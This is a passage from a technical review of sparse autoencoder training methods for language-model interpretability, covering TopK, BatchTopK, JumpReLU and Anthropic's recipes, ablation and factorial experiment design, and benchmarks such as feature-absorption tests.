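The last row is the formula's second term, an error floor that doesn't depend on width. The team had not expected a floor, since a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything. The formula therefore can't hold at every width, but it fitted the data much better with the floor. The team suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which extra latents barely help to reconstruct. When it trained SAEs on purely random data with 768 dimensions, the error fell as the width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations.

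The formula also fails when k is close to the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, SAEs with k = 512 learned many latents that were active on a large share of tokens, and the team found these noticeably harder to interpret.

The team trained SAEs with k = 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. SAEs on larger models needed more latents to reach a given error, and their error fell more slowly as they got wider. The team's largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens, but the team ran out of compute before training was complete.

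### Keeping latents alive

TopK doesn't prevent dead latents, because a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues used two remedies.

The first is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients. The trainer computes the residual, e = x − x̂, and ranks the dead latents among themselves by their encoder outputs. It keeps the highest, typically 512 of them, and decodes these into an estimate of the residual, ê. The full loss is

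loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is usually 1/32. The dead latents no longer have to outrank living ones to get a gradient, and the gradient pushes them towards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. AuxK reuses the encoder outputs that the trainer has already computed, so it adds only about 10% to the compute, far less than ghost gradients did. On very large SAEs it occasionally produced an invalid number, which the team replaced with zero to keep the run from collapsing.

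The second remedy is tied initialisation, which Anthropic's April recipe also used. The encoder and decoder weights start as transposes of each other, so each latent initially responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder then train separately.

The team tested the remedies on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. In a separate test with 131,072 latents, tied initialisation also lowered the reconstruction error substantially. Scaling the initial encoder weights to give reconstructions the right size had no effect with tied initialisation and was slightly harmful without it.

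With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. Gao and colleagues contrast this with an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

### Which results hold for both models

A footnote in the paper says that each result either looked similar on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 family or came from only one of them. It doesn't list which is which, but the individual experiments show most of it:

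| Result | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 family |
|---|---|---|
| TopK does less damage to predictions than other encoders | Yes | Yes, though the team had less confidence in these runs |
| Wider SAEs need more tokens to finish training | Yes | Yes |
| Formula for error by width and k | Not shown | Yes |
| Larger language models need wider SAEs | Not shown | Yes |
| Effects of AuxK and tied initialisation | Yes | Not shown |
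| TopK latents have better simple descriptions than ReLU latents | Yes | Not shown |

The evidence for the two remedies therefore comes from a much smaller model than GPT-4. The low share of dead latents in the GPT-4 SAE suggests that the remedies also work at that scale, but it's unclear how much each contributed without a GPT-4 run that leaves one out. OpenAI released its code and its SAEs for GPT-2 small, so other researchers can check the GPT-2 work, but they can't repeat the GPT-4 experiments without access to the model's activations.

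### What a fixed k costs

Gao and colleagues listed the fixed number of active latents first among the limitations of their method. They would have preferred to fix only the average and let the number vary from token to token. They found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the language model has read more by then and represents more features. But TopK gives these tokens the same number of latents as tokens near the start.

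A fixed k also makes the SAE less flexible after training. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs and changed the number of latents the encoder keeps. Raising this number slightly above the training value reduced the error, but raising it further increased the error substantially. They described this as a kind of overfitting to k.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with k and 4k active latents at once, adding one-eighth of the error at 4k to the error at k. The resulting SAE worked with any number of active latents, but did slightly worse at k than one trained only for k. One suggestion in a discussion of their work was to train a separate SAE for each k instead.

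With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on how many others have larger outputs, so checking a single latent requires computing all of them. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an SAE with k = 64 on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Before using the SAE's latents to detect properties of text, the paper replaced TopK with a single threshold, chosen so that 64 latents were active per token on average. Each latent could then be computed separately.

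### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK* (Bussmann, 2024), a forum post from 20 July, proposed pooling the encoder's outputs for a whole batch of n tokens and keeping the n × k largest, instead of keeping the k largest for each token. Tokens still have k active latents on average, but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

Take a batch of four tokens and an average k of 2. Each token has four latents, and the encoder keeps eight outputs in total:

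| Token | Encoder outputs, largest first | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.0, 0.4 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.1, 1.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.1, 1.7 | 2.1, 1.7 |
| C | 2.6, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2 | 2.6, 1.9 | 2.6, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2 |
| D | 1.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose the four decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the outputs are the true strengths of the features. Dropping a latent then adds the square of its strength to the error. TopK drops the 1.5 and the 1.2 on token C, which adds 3.69 to the error. It keeps the 0.4 on token A and the 0.6 on token D instead, which avoids only 0.52. The average error per token is 1.05 for TopK and 0.26 for BatchTopK.

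This example also shows how BatchTopK relates to JumpReLU's loss, which adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. With any λ between 0.36 and 1.44, minimizing this loss would keep the same eight latents that BatchTopK keeps. BatchTopK users set L0, which determines the implied penalty, instead of setting the penalty and getting whatever L0 results, as JumpReLU users do. *Priors in Time* (2025) also describes TopK and BatchTopK in terms of penalties. TopK implies a different penalty per active latent for each token, while BatchTopK implies the same one across the whole batch.

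Because BatchTopK selects latents over a whole batch, a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold and activates every latent whose encoder output exceeds it. The threshold is the average, over several batches, of the smallest output kept in each batch. In the example, the smallest is 1.2. If two other batches gave 1.0 and 1.1, the threshold would be 1.1. The finished SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for all its latents, and its L0 is close to k but not exactly k.

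### How much BatchTopK gained

The July post was based on a single set of runs, and Bussmann warned that the result might be a fluke. In December, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) followed up with tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with each SAE trained on a billion tokens and k set to 16, 32 or 64.

BatchTopK generally had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma, and did less damage to the language model's predictions. The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK was better on both measures at every L0 tested. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations more accurately at every L0, but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. JumpReLU did less damage at k = 32 and k = 64.

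The researchers also counted how many latents a BatchTopK SAE activated on each token. Some tokens had one active latent and others more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Most of the gain must come from differences among ordinary tokens, because using fewer latents on the marker frees few for the rest of the text. With k = 32 and a text of the maximum length, 128 tokens, using one latent for the marker frees 31 for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a latent each.

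The comparison with JumpReLU is weaker than the one with TopK. All the SAEs used the same learning rate, and the researchers trained JumpReLU with only three values of λ on each model, chosen to give an L0 near 16, 32 and 64. They also didn't test how interpretable the latents were, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. That is plausible, though the tanh penalty is a reason to check.

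Bussmann and colleagues overstated BatchTopK's advantage over JumpReLU in controlling L0. They said JumpReLU needs a lot of trial and error to reach a given L0, but the JumpReLU paper had already described a version of its loss that trains towards a chosen L0. BatchTopK is still simpler, since it needs neither a penalty coefficient nor an approximate gradient for the threshold. Researchers still use it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, applies it to every SAE in its experiments.

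### Reducing the cost of the encoder

Neither TopK nor BatchTopK reduces the encoder's compute. The decoder needs only the directions of the active latents, and Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the rest, which can in theory cut training compute by up to a factor of six. But the encoder must compute an output for every latent to find the largest ones. In very wide SAEs, this step takes much of the compute, and storing the outputs takes much of the memory.

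Switch SAEs, another design from 2024, reduce the encoder's computation by dividing the latents among many small SAEs, called experts. A trained router chooses an expert for each token, and only that expert's encoder runs. With 32 experts of equal size, the encoder does about one thirty-second of the work per token, though the router adds a small amount of computation. In the developers' tests, this gave a lower training loss for the same compute. However, a token can use only its own expert's latents. A feature that occurs in tokens sent to several experts needs a separate latent in each, and these duplicates take up some of the width.

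## Replications and combinations since June 2024

Between April and December 2024, four papers each introduced a new encoder that came first or tied for first in that paper's comparisons. These results could reflect steady progress, or each team could have tuned its own method better than the rival methods.

A replication helps to tell the two apart by testing whether a gain holds with another team's code, language model and baseline. A combination tests whether the gains from two changes add up in one SAE. They should roughly do so if the changes fix different faults, but if both fix the same fault, the second change adds little. Such an overlap may explain why ghost gradients stopped helping once Anthropic had changed other parts of its setup.

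### Anthropic's test of gated and TopK SAEs

In its *Circuits Updates* of June 2024, Anthropic compared gated and TopK SAEs with its standard L1 SAE. The team wanted to know whether it could reproduce their lower error at a given L0, and whether their latents would be harder to interpret, as had happened with the tanh penalty.

Both designs again had clearly lower error than the standard SAE, and they performed about equally. The team disclosed that it had put less work into optimising them than into the standard SAE. For example, it hadn't added an auxiliary loss like AuxK to the TopK SAEs. Their win is more convincing because this imbalance favoured the standard SAE. The gated SAE paper's comparison was less convincing because its L1 baseline sometimes lost nearly all its latents.

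The tie between gated and TopK SAEs is weaker evidence, because the team let decoder vectors take any length in the gated SAEs but not in the TopK ones, and more tuning might have put either design ahead.

The designs differed in how often their latents were active:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
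| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic concluded that both new designs have more latents that are frequently active than the standard one. For gated SAEs, this depends on the cutoff, since they have far more latents active on over 0.1% of tokens but slightly fewer active on over 1%. The standard SAE relies much more on rare latents. It has an average of 38 active latents per token (its L0). The 13 latents above 1% account for at most 13 of these, and the 347 between 0.1% and 1% account for at most 3.5. At least 21 must therefore come from latents that are each active on less than 0.1% of tokens, and there must be more than 21,000 such latents.

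The team compared interpretability by scoring 100 latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated each latent's consistency from 1 to 5, based on how clearly the texts that activate it share a pattern. They also rated its complexity, from a single token up to a unifying theme across varied texts. Raters saw the texts that activated the latent most strongly, plus examples from the top seven bands of activation strength. The team hid the lower bands because weak activations look different in gated and TopK SAEs, which would have revealed the SAE type, and because they doubted that weak activations matter much.

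The scores showed no discernible difference. But hiding the weak activations removed the part of the data where the designs visibly differ, so the result covers only medium and strong activations. The sample was also small. If the 100 latents came equally from the four SAEs in the table, and scores within each SAE had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone could easily produce a half-point gap between two SAEs. The team thought its error bars were too narrow, because a couple of unintelligible latents can shift an average a lot.

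An automated test similar to the one in the JumpReLU paper covered 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A gated SAE and the TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE with a lower L0 and a much higher error. The team cautioned that latents with fewer weak activations may simply be easier to predict.

Anthropic also inspected the most frequently active latents in a TopK SAE with k = 20 and about 256,000 latents, trained on an 18-layer model, and saw no serious problem. But with k = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that trainers should use the new designs' lower error to aim for a lower L0. It also came to think that the tanh penalty might not be so harmful in wide, very sparse SAEs.

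### Where the rankings conflict

| Source | Ranking | Language models | Width | Learning rates for the rival designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE paper | Gated above ReLU | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Usually 131,072 for gated | Searched on GELU-1L, two tried elsewhere |
| Gao and colleagues | TopK above ReLU; level with gated on error, ahead on prediction loss | GPT-2 small, with some runs on GPT-4 | 32,768 and 131,072 | Four for ReLU, three for gated |
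| Anthropic, June 2024 | TopK level with gated, both above standard | Anthropic's own | Not stated for the main comparison | Not stated |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | JumpReLU above gated, and level with TopK or slightly above | Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | One for all designs, 0.00007 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | BatchTopK above TopK; above JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, mixed on Gemma | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | 3,072 to 24,576 | One for all designs, 0.0003 |

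One conflict is over how gated and TopK SAEs compare. Anthropic found that they performed equally well. In the JumpReLU paper, however, JumpReLU SAEs consistently beat gated SAEs but sometimes only matched TopK SAEs, which implies that TopK beat gated in those cases.

Much of this conflict may come from the choice of measure. Gao and colleagues call TopK "comparable" to gated when they measure only error, but the best performer overall when they also count prediction loss. Anthropic compared the designs on error, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used prediction loss as their main measure. This explanation would allow all the results to be correct, but it isn't certain because the models and widths also differed between papers.

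The choice of measure also partly explains the conflicting claims about JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The BatchTopK paper claims consistently better reconstruction than JumpReLU in its introduction, but only "comparable performance" in its abstract. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK always beat JumpReLU on reconstruction error but not always on prediction loss, which fits both claims.

On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK scored best on both measures, but the training settings may have affected this result. Bussmann and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs on one-eighth as many tokens as Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced the method, and with a learning rate about four times as high. They also used ordinary momentum in the optimiser, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had turned off, partly to suit JumpReLU.

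JumpReLU's bandwidth, the width of the window around each threshold, may also have had a different effect in the two setups. Both teams set it to 0.001, but Rajamanoharan's team chose that value for activations with an average squared length of 1, and Bussmann's team doesn't state how it scaled its activations. If Bussmann's team used activations ten times longer, the same window would be a tenth as wide relative to the data, and fewer tokens would train the threshold.

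Bussmann and colleagues objected that the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with significantly different L0 values. The objection is fair for the paper's interpretability studies, which used the available SAEs closest to certain L0 targets or pooled SAEs with different L0 values. It matters much less for the main result, a set of curves with L0 on the horizontal axis.

The choice of which tokens to score can change the numbers more than any of these settings. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard SAE on GPT-2 has a normalised error of 0.007 when measured on the total variance and 0.149 when measured only on what the paper calls content, which suggests that about 95% of the total variance lies outside the content. Rajamanoharan and colleagues excluded start- and end-of-text markers from their scores. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to length 1 and thought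 the main effect was to give the first tokens less weight. Bussmann's team mentions neither step. The errors these three teams report therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same language model and L0.

Later comparisons suggest that the choice between these encoders matters less than the rest of the setup. *SynthSAEBench* found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which have similar designs, detected known features in artificial data almost equally well when L0 was 20 or 25.

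*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured how much removing individual latents damages a language model. Across SAEs trained on different models, removing TopK latents did more damage than removing JumpReLU latents, but the order reversed among SAEs of equal width on one layer of Gemma 2 2B (p = 0.036). The study also compared two sets of JumpReLU SAEs for that layer, one released by Google DeepMind and one by outside researchers. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the median damage was 0.51 for DeepMind's SAEs and 2.06 for the others, an almost threefold difference (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵). Both sets used the same type of encoder, so the difference must come from elsewhere in the setup, possibly from the length of the decoder directions, which DeepMind fixed at 1.

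### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2025 combined ideas from several of these lines of work. The encoder is Google DeepMind's JumpReLU, and the sparsity penalty is tanh, which Anthropic had put aside a year earlier. Write z for a latent's raw encoder output, θ for its threshold and ‖d‖ for the length of its decoder direction. The loss is the squared error plus two terms for each latent:

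λ tanh(4f‖d‖) + μ ReLU(θ − z)‖d‖

The tanh term includes the length of the decoder direction, as the April 2024 penalty did. For a direction of length 1, tanh(4f) is 0.38 at an activation of 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5 and 0.999 at 1. The recipe keeps the April 2024 data scaling, under which an activation of 1 is weak. Above that strength, the penalty effectively adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent. If λ is 20, a latent acting alone lowers the total loss only if its strength exceeds √20, about 4.5. The penalty is flat at that strength, so it causes no shrinkage.

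Anthropic's tanh penalty is close to the count of active latents that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used. The main difference is that a penalty on the count can train only the thresholds, while Anthropic lets the tanh penalty's gradient reach all of the SAE's weights.

The μ term, which the team calls the pre-act loss, is meant to prevent dead latents. If a latent's threshold is 1 and its raw output is −2, the term is 3μ, and its gradient pushes the output up towards the threshold. Every token on which the latent is inactive adds another small push. A typical latent is inactive on almost every token, so μ is only 0.000003.

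The recipe's starting offsets also help keep latents alive. The team runs a sample of data through the encoder and sets each latent's offset so that the latent is active on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the width. In an SAE with 100,000 latents, each latent starts out active on 10% of tokens, and about 10,000 are active on each token. The SAE therefore starts with far more active latents than it should end up with, and all of them receive gradients. The penalty weight λ, which pushes the SAE towards sparsity, then rises from zero over the whole of training, instead of over the first 5% as in April 2024.

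As in April, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, but it is now scaled down. At least three parts of the recipe (the μ term, the starting offsets and the transposed start) guard against dead latents, and the slow rise in λ may be a fourth. All of them may be necessary, or one or two might be enough. Anthropic said it hadn't "extensively ablated" its decisions and offered the setup as a starting point for other groups.

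Anyone copying the recipe also has to resolve some ambiguities:

- **Penalty weight.** The note gives λ as "around 10" in one place and 20 as a reasonable default in another.
- **Starting threshold.** The trained number is the logarithm of the threshold, and the note starts it at 0.1. Taken literally, that makes the threshold about 1.1. If 0.1 was meant to be the threshold itself, it is eleven times smaller.
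- **The μ term.** The printed formula has the latent's final activation where z stands above. That activation is zero whenever the latent is silent, so the term would give the encoder's weights no gradient. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that the team meant the raw output.

An earlier version of the note also gave the wrong range for the random starting weights, which the team later corrected. Other researchers have still used the recipe. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), for instance, used it to train JumpReLU SAEs to study how the choice of L0 affects what latents learn. This shows that the recipe works outside Anthropic, but not which parts of it make it work.

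### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

The usual ablation changes one component and leaves the rest alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this carefully, with ten random initialisations for each setup and the same batches in the same order. These are the median results for some of the changes:

| Change to the standard SAE (k = 64) | Living latents | Normalised error on content |
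|---|---|---|
| None | 2,864 | 0.149 |
| Half the width | 1,530 | 0.176 |
| Double the width | 4,852 | 0.131 |
| k = 32 | 2,977 | 0.183 |
| k = 128 | 2,639 | 0.113 |

Doubling the width cuts the error by 12%, and doubling k cuts it by 24%. If the two effects were independent, doubling both would bring the error to about 0.100. No SAE in the table has both changes, so the table can't confirm this estimate. The effects may not be independent, because in the scaling formula of Gao and colleagues extra width helps more when k is larger.

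A crossed experiment tests each change both with and without the other. Gao's team ran a small one on the encoder's starting weights.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests a new encoder score with and without an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The new score uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. With the auxiliary loss, at least 99% of latents stayed alive under both the old and new scores, and explained variance differed by no more than 0.4%. Without it, SAEs with the main version of the new score had fewer dead latents and reconstructed better at every layer tested in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The new score and the auxiliary loss therefore partly fix the same problem, dead latents, which a test that always kept the auxiliary loss would have missed. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because the main runs used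 65,536 latents and the runs without the auxiliary loss used 16,384.

With the auxiliary loss on, the new score had a 14.6% advantage on another test, which uses a few latents to classify text. Hardly any latents were dead under either score, so preventing dead latents can't explain that gain.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a variant of the gated design on Pythia-1B. Without the auxiliary term, 98.7% of latents died and explained variance fell to 0.31, from about 0.72 in the normal setup. This supports the original gated paper's case for including such a term. Weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 on the term gave the same explained variance to within 0.001 at equal L0. The weight did change the L0 that a given λ produced, so someone comparing weights at a fixed λ might have mistaken that shift for a difference in quality.

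Some newer proposals are designed as combinations. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin and Townsend (2026) start from a trained ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE, replace its activation function with a trainable one that adds 20 parameters, and fine-tune the SAE at the same L0. Reconstruction improved for all three designs on three language models. The gains over JumpReLU and TopK can't come only from removing L1 shrinkage, because neither uses an L1 penalty. But fine-tuning alone might improve an SAE, so the relevant baseline is one that keeps its original activation function and gets the same extra training, a control that Wright and Sharkey used in 2024.

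In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) made several small changes to TopK and reported that the changes together lower the error and make repeated training runs agree better. The changes can be useful as a package, but a trainer who wants to add one of them to another recipe needs to know what it contributes by itself.

### Eight setups for about $24

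A factorial experiment tests every combination of a set of changes. For example, one could switch three parts of Anthropic's January recipe on or off: the tanh penalty (with L1 as the alternative), the pre-act loss and the starting offsets. This gives eight setups. Training each with three random seeds takes 24 sweeps, where a sweep is a set of SAEs with different L0 values. Sweeps are necessary because the same λ has different effects under L1 and tanh, so the setups are comparable only at equal L0.

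The developers of SAEBench, a shared set of tests for SAEs, estimate that it costs around $1 to train six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B activations from 200 million tokens, including the cost of generating the activations. At that rate, training all 144 SAEs in the experiment would cost about $24. Trying three learning rates for each setup, so that none does worse only because the rate suits another setup better, would raise the cost to about $72.

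Suppose the average errors at an L0 of 50 came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tanh penalty | Pre-act loss | Starting offsets | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 0.200 |
| On | Off | Off | 0.190 |
| Off | On | Off | 0.180 |
| Off | Off | On | 0.180 |
| On | On | Off | 0.170 |
| On | Off | On | 0.170 |
| Off | On | On | 0.178 |
| On | On | On | 0.168 |

Tanh lowers the error by 0.010 in every setting, so its gain adds to those from the other changes. The pre-act loss and the starting offsets each lower the error by 0.020 when used alone, but combining them lowers it by only 0.022 because in this example they fix the same problem.

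Neither of the usual ablations would show that. A researcher who adds one change at a time to the basic setup finds gains of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.020, and expects the full recipe to reach 0.150, but it reaches 0.168. A researcher who removes one part at a time from the full recipe finds that dropping either the pre-act loss or the starting offsets lowers the result by only 0.002, and may conclude that neither matters, even though dropping both lowers it by 0.022.

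A factorial experiment also uses its runs efficiently, because all 24 sweeps contribute to the estimate of tanh's effect, 12 with it and 12 without. If repeated runs of one setup have a standard deviation of 0.001, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0008 for a comparison of just two setups with three seeds each. The estimate of the interaction between the other two changes also has a standard error of about 0.0008, so an interaction of 0.018 would be unmistakable.

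Reconstruction scores can vary little between seeds. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, explained variance varied by about 0.0005 across three seeds, little enough to resolve a difference of 0.0024 between two versions of the encoder. Other measures are noisier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had some weights frozen at or near their random starting values, using three seeds each. The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, at classifying text with a single latent in 21, and at changing the language model's output through the latents in 20.

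Close variants of one design are even harder to tell apart. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four such variants with three seeds each and found that only 7 of 34 SAEBench measures, four of them reconstruction measures, could distinguish the variants with confidence. A $24 experiment could therefore show how the three changes combine to affect reconstruction error, but might reveal little about interpretability. Chanin argues that SAEs will improve through an accumulation of small gains, which current benchmarks can't reliably detect.

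### Why small runs can mislead

Some problems barely appear at small scale. Dead latents are most common in very wide SAEs, so the pre-act loss and the starting offsets might both look useless with 16,000 latents but be necessary with millions. Conversely, ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but little on larger ones.

Short training runs can also be misleading about which latents an SAE will learn, even when they estimate its reconstruction error well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final level with much less than the full data, but the latents kept changing. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after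 50 million. Two setups with the same error early in training might therefore go on to learn different latents.

Repeating the whole factorial experiment at full scale would be expensive. The SAEs in the JumpReLU paper were eight times as wide as those in the $1 estimate and trained on 40 times as many tokens. If cost rises in proportion to both, 24 such sweeps would cost about $7,700, before allowing for the larger language model. It would be cheaper to run all eight setups at small scale, then train only the full recipe and a few reduced versions at the intended size. One reduced version should omit both changes that seemed to overlap, because small-scale results are most likely to be misleading there.

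In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve SAEs on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*. Claude combined several changes, including an encoder based on an algorithm it found in a 2010 paper, and raised the score for detecting the known features from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. The researcher had not yet checked whether the improvements carry over to language models and advised readers not to adopt them all. In the discussion of the post, the researcher suspected that Claude had over-optimised for that one synthetic model, and planned to build a set of models with different properties as a more robust test.

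## Shared benchmarks and what they changed, 2024 to 2026

Most of the encoder comparisons ranked SAEs by reconstruction error or prediction loss at a given L0. Researchers already had reasons to distrust that ranking, such as Anthropic's experience with the tanh penalty. Starting in 2024, several groups instead established facts about a language model without using an SAE, then checked whether the SAE's latents matched them.

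### A task with known features

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a task whose mechanism was already known. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Other researchers had traced the parts of the model that do this and found that they depend on the repeated name, the unrepeated name and which of the two comes first.

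Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each possible value of each fact. For example, the direction for "the unrepeated name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding three such directions to the overall average gives a good approximation of the activation. Swapping one direction for another edits a single fact. After such edits, the model's answer matched the intended one more than 80% of the time.

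These hand-made directions gave the team a standard for judging SAEs. SAEs trained on general web text had many latents with clear meanings that matched what was known about the mechanism. They were much worse for editing, where a detectable effect often required changing 32 or more latents, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. They edited about as well as SAEs trained on the task's own sentences with random, frozen decoder directions. An SAE can therefore have readable latents that give little control over the model.

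The team also found a failure it called feature occlusion. At one site, the model represents both names, and both affect its answer. Across a wide range of widths and penalties, SAEs trained there learned latents for many of the unrepeated names but few of the repeated ones. The directions for the unrepeated names were slightly longer. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names. The reconstruction error gives more weight to longer directions, whether or not they affect the model's answer more.

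Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might have narrowed the gap. A larger obstacle was that researchers have worked out few tasks in the detail their method requires.

### How a latent can lose part of its feature

Spelling is a much easier source of known answers, because anyone can list the tokens that start with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used it to study a failure they called feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in certain cases and a more specific latent activates instead.

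Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as (0, 1). The token "sand" then has the activation (1, 0). The token "short" has the activation (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Here are two SAEs that reconstruct both tokens exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
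| Decoder direction of latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latent activations on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Number active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing SAE, latent 1 has encoder weights (1, −1), so it outputs 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". Latent 2 alone supplies both features on "short".

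Both SAEs reconstruct the input without error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. That penalty is lower for the absorbing SAE, whether it measures the sum of the activations or the number of active latents. TopK has no sparsity penalty but creates a similar incentive, because using one fewer latent for "short" lets the SAE use another latent for something else.

Chanin and colleagues proved a more general version. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The reconstruction stays perfect at every value of δ, while the sum of activations on "short" is 2 − δ. In the proof, the decoder direction of latent 2 grows longer as it absorbs the other feature, which many SAEs don't allow. If its length stays at 1, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls continuously from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases. At δ = 0.5, the sum is 1.62, but both latents are still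 active. An L1 penalty therefore falls with every small step towards absorption, while a penalty on the number of active latents falls only once latent 1 switches off.

A small experiment supports this explanation. The team trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the team made one feature occur only alongside another and changed nothing else, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. This did not affect the two unrelated features.

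Absorption is hard to notice by reading the texts that activate a latent, because the error is in the texts where the latent should have been active and wasn't. Everything that activates latent 1 starts with S, so the label "starts with S" looks correct.

### Measuring absorption

The example of "short" comes from Gemma Scope, a large set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) But the latent does not activate on "short", and a latent for variants of that word activates instead.

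The "short" latent's decoder direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does. But the "short" latent is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Deleting it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over information that the model uses to spell the word.

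To count such cases, the team gave the model prompts that ask for a word's first letter, and measured an absorption rate for each SAE:

1. Train a linear probe to detect each letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for that letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, where a wider SAE has, for example, separate latents for "L" and "l".
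3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. Estimate how much deleting each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the right letter.
5. Count a token as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

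The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. Wider SAEs and those with a lower L0 had more of it, and tuning either setting reduced absorption but did not remove it. Most of the SAEs tested were JumpReLU SAEs, but the team also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs in smaller tests on two other language models.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and thought the rate was probably too low because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, or where the main latent is weakly active instead of inactive. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to a later token, so deleting latents on the original token no longer matters.

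First letters are also unusual features, so an SAE might absorb them more or less than others. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the first-letter test and the 0.03 threshold, which suggests they have become a common standard for judging new designs.

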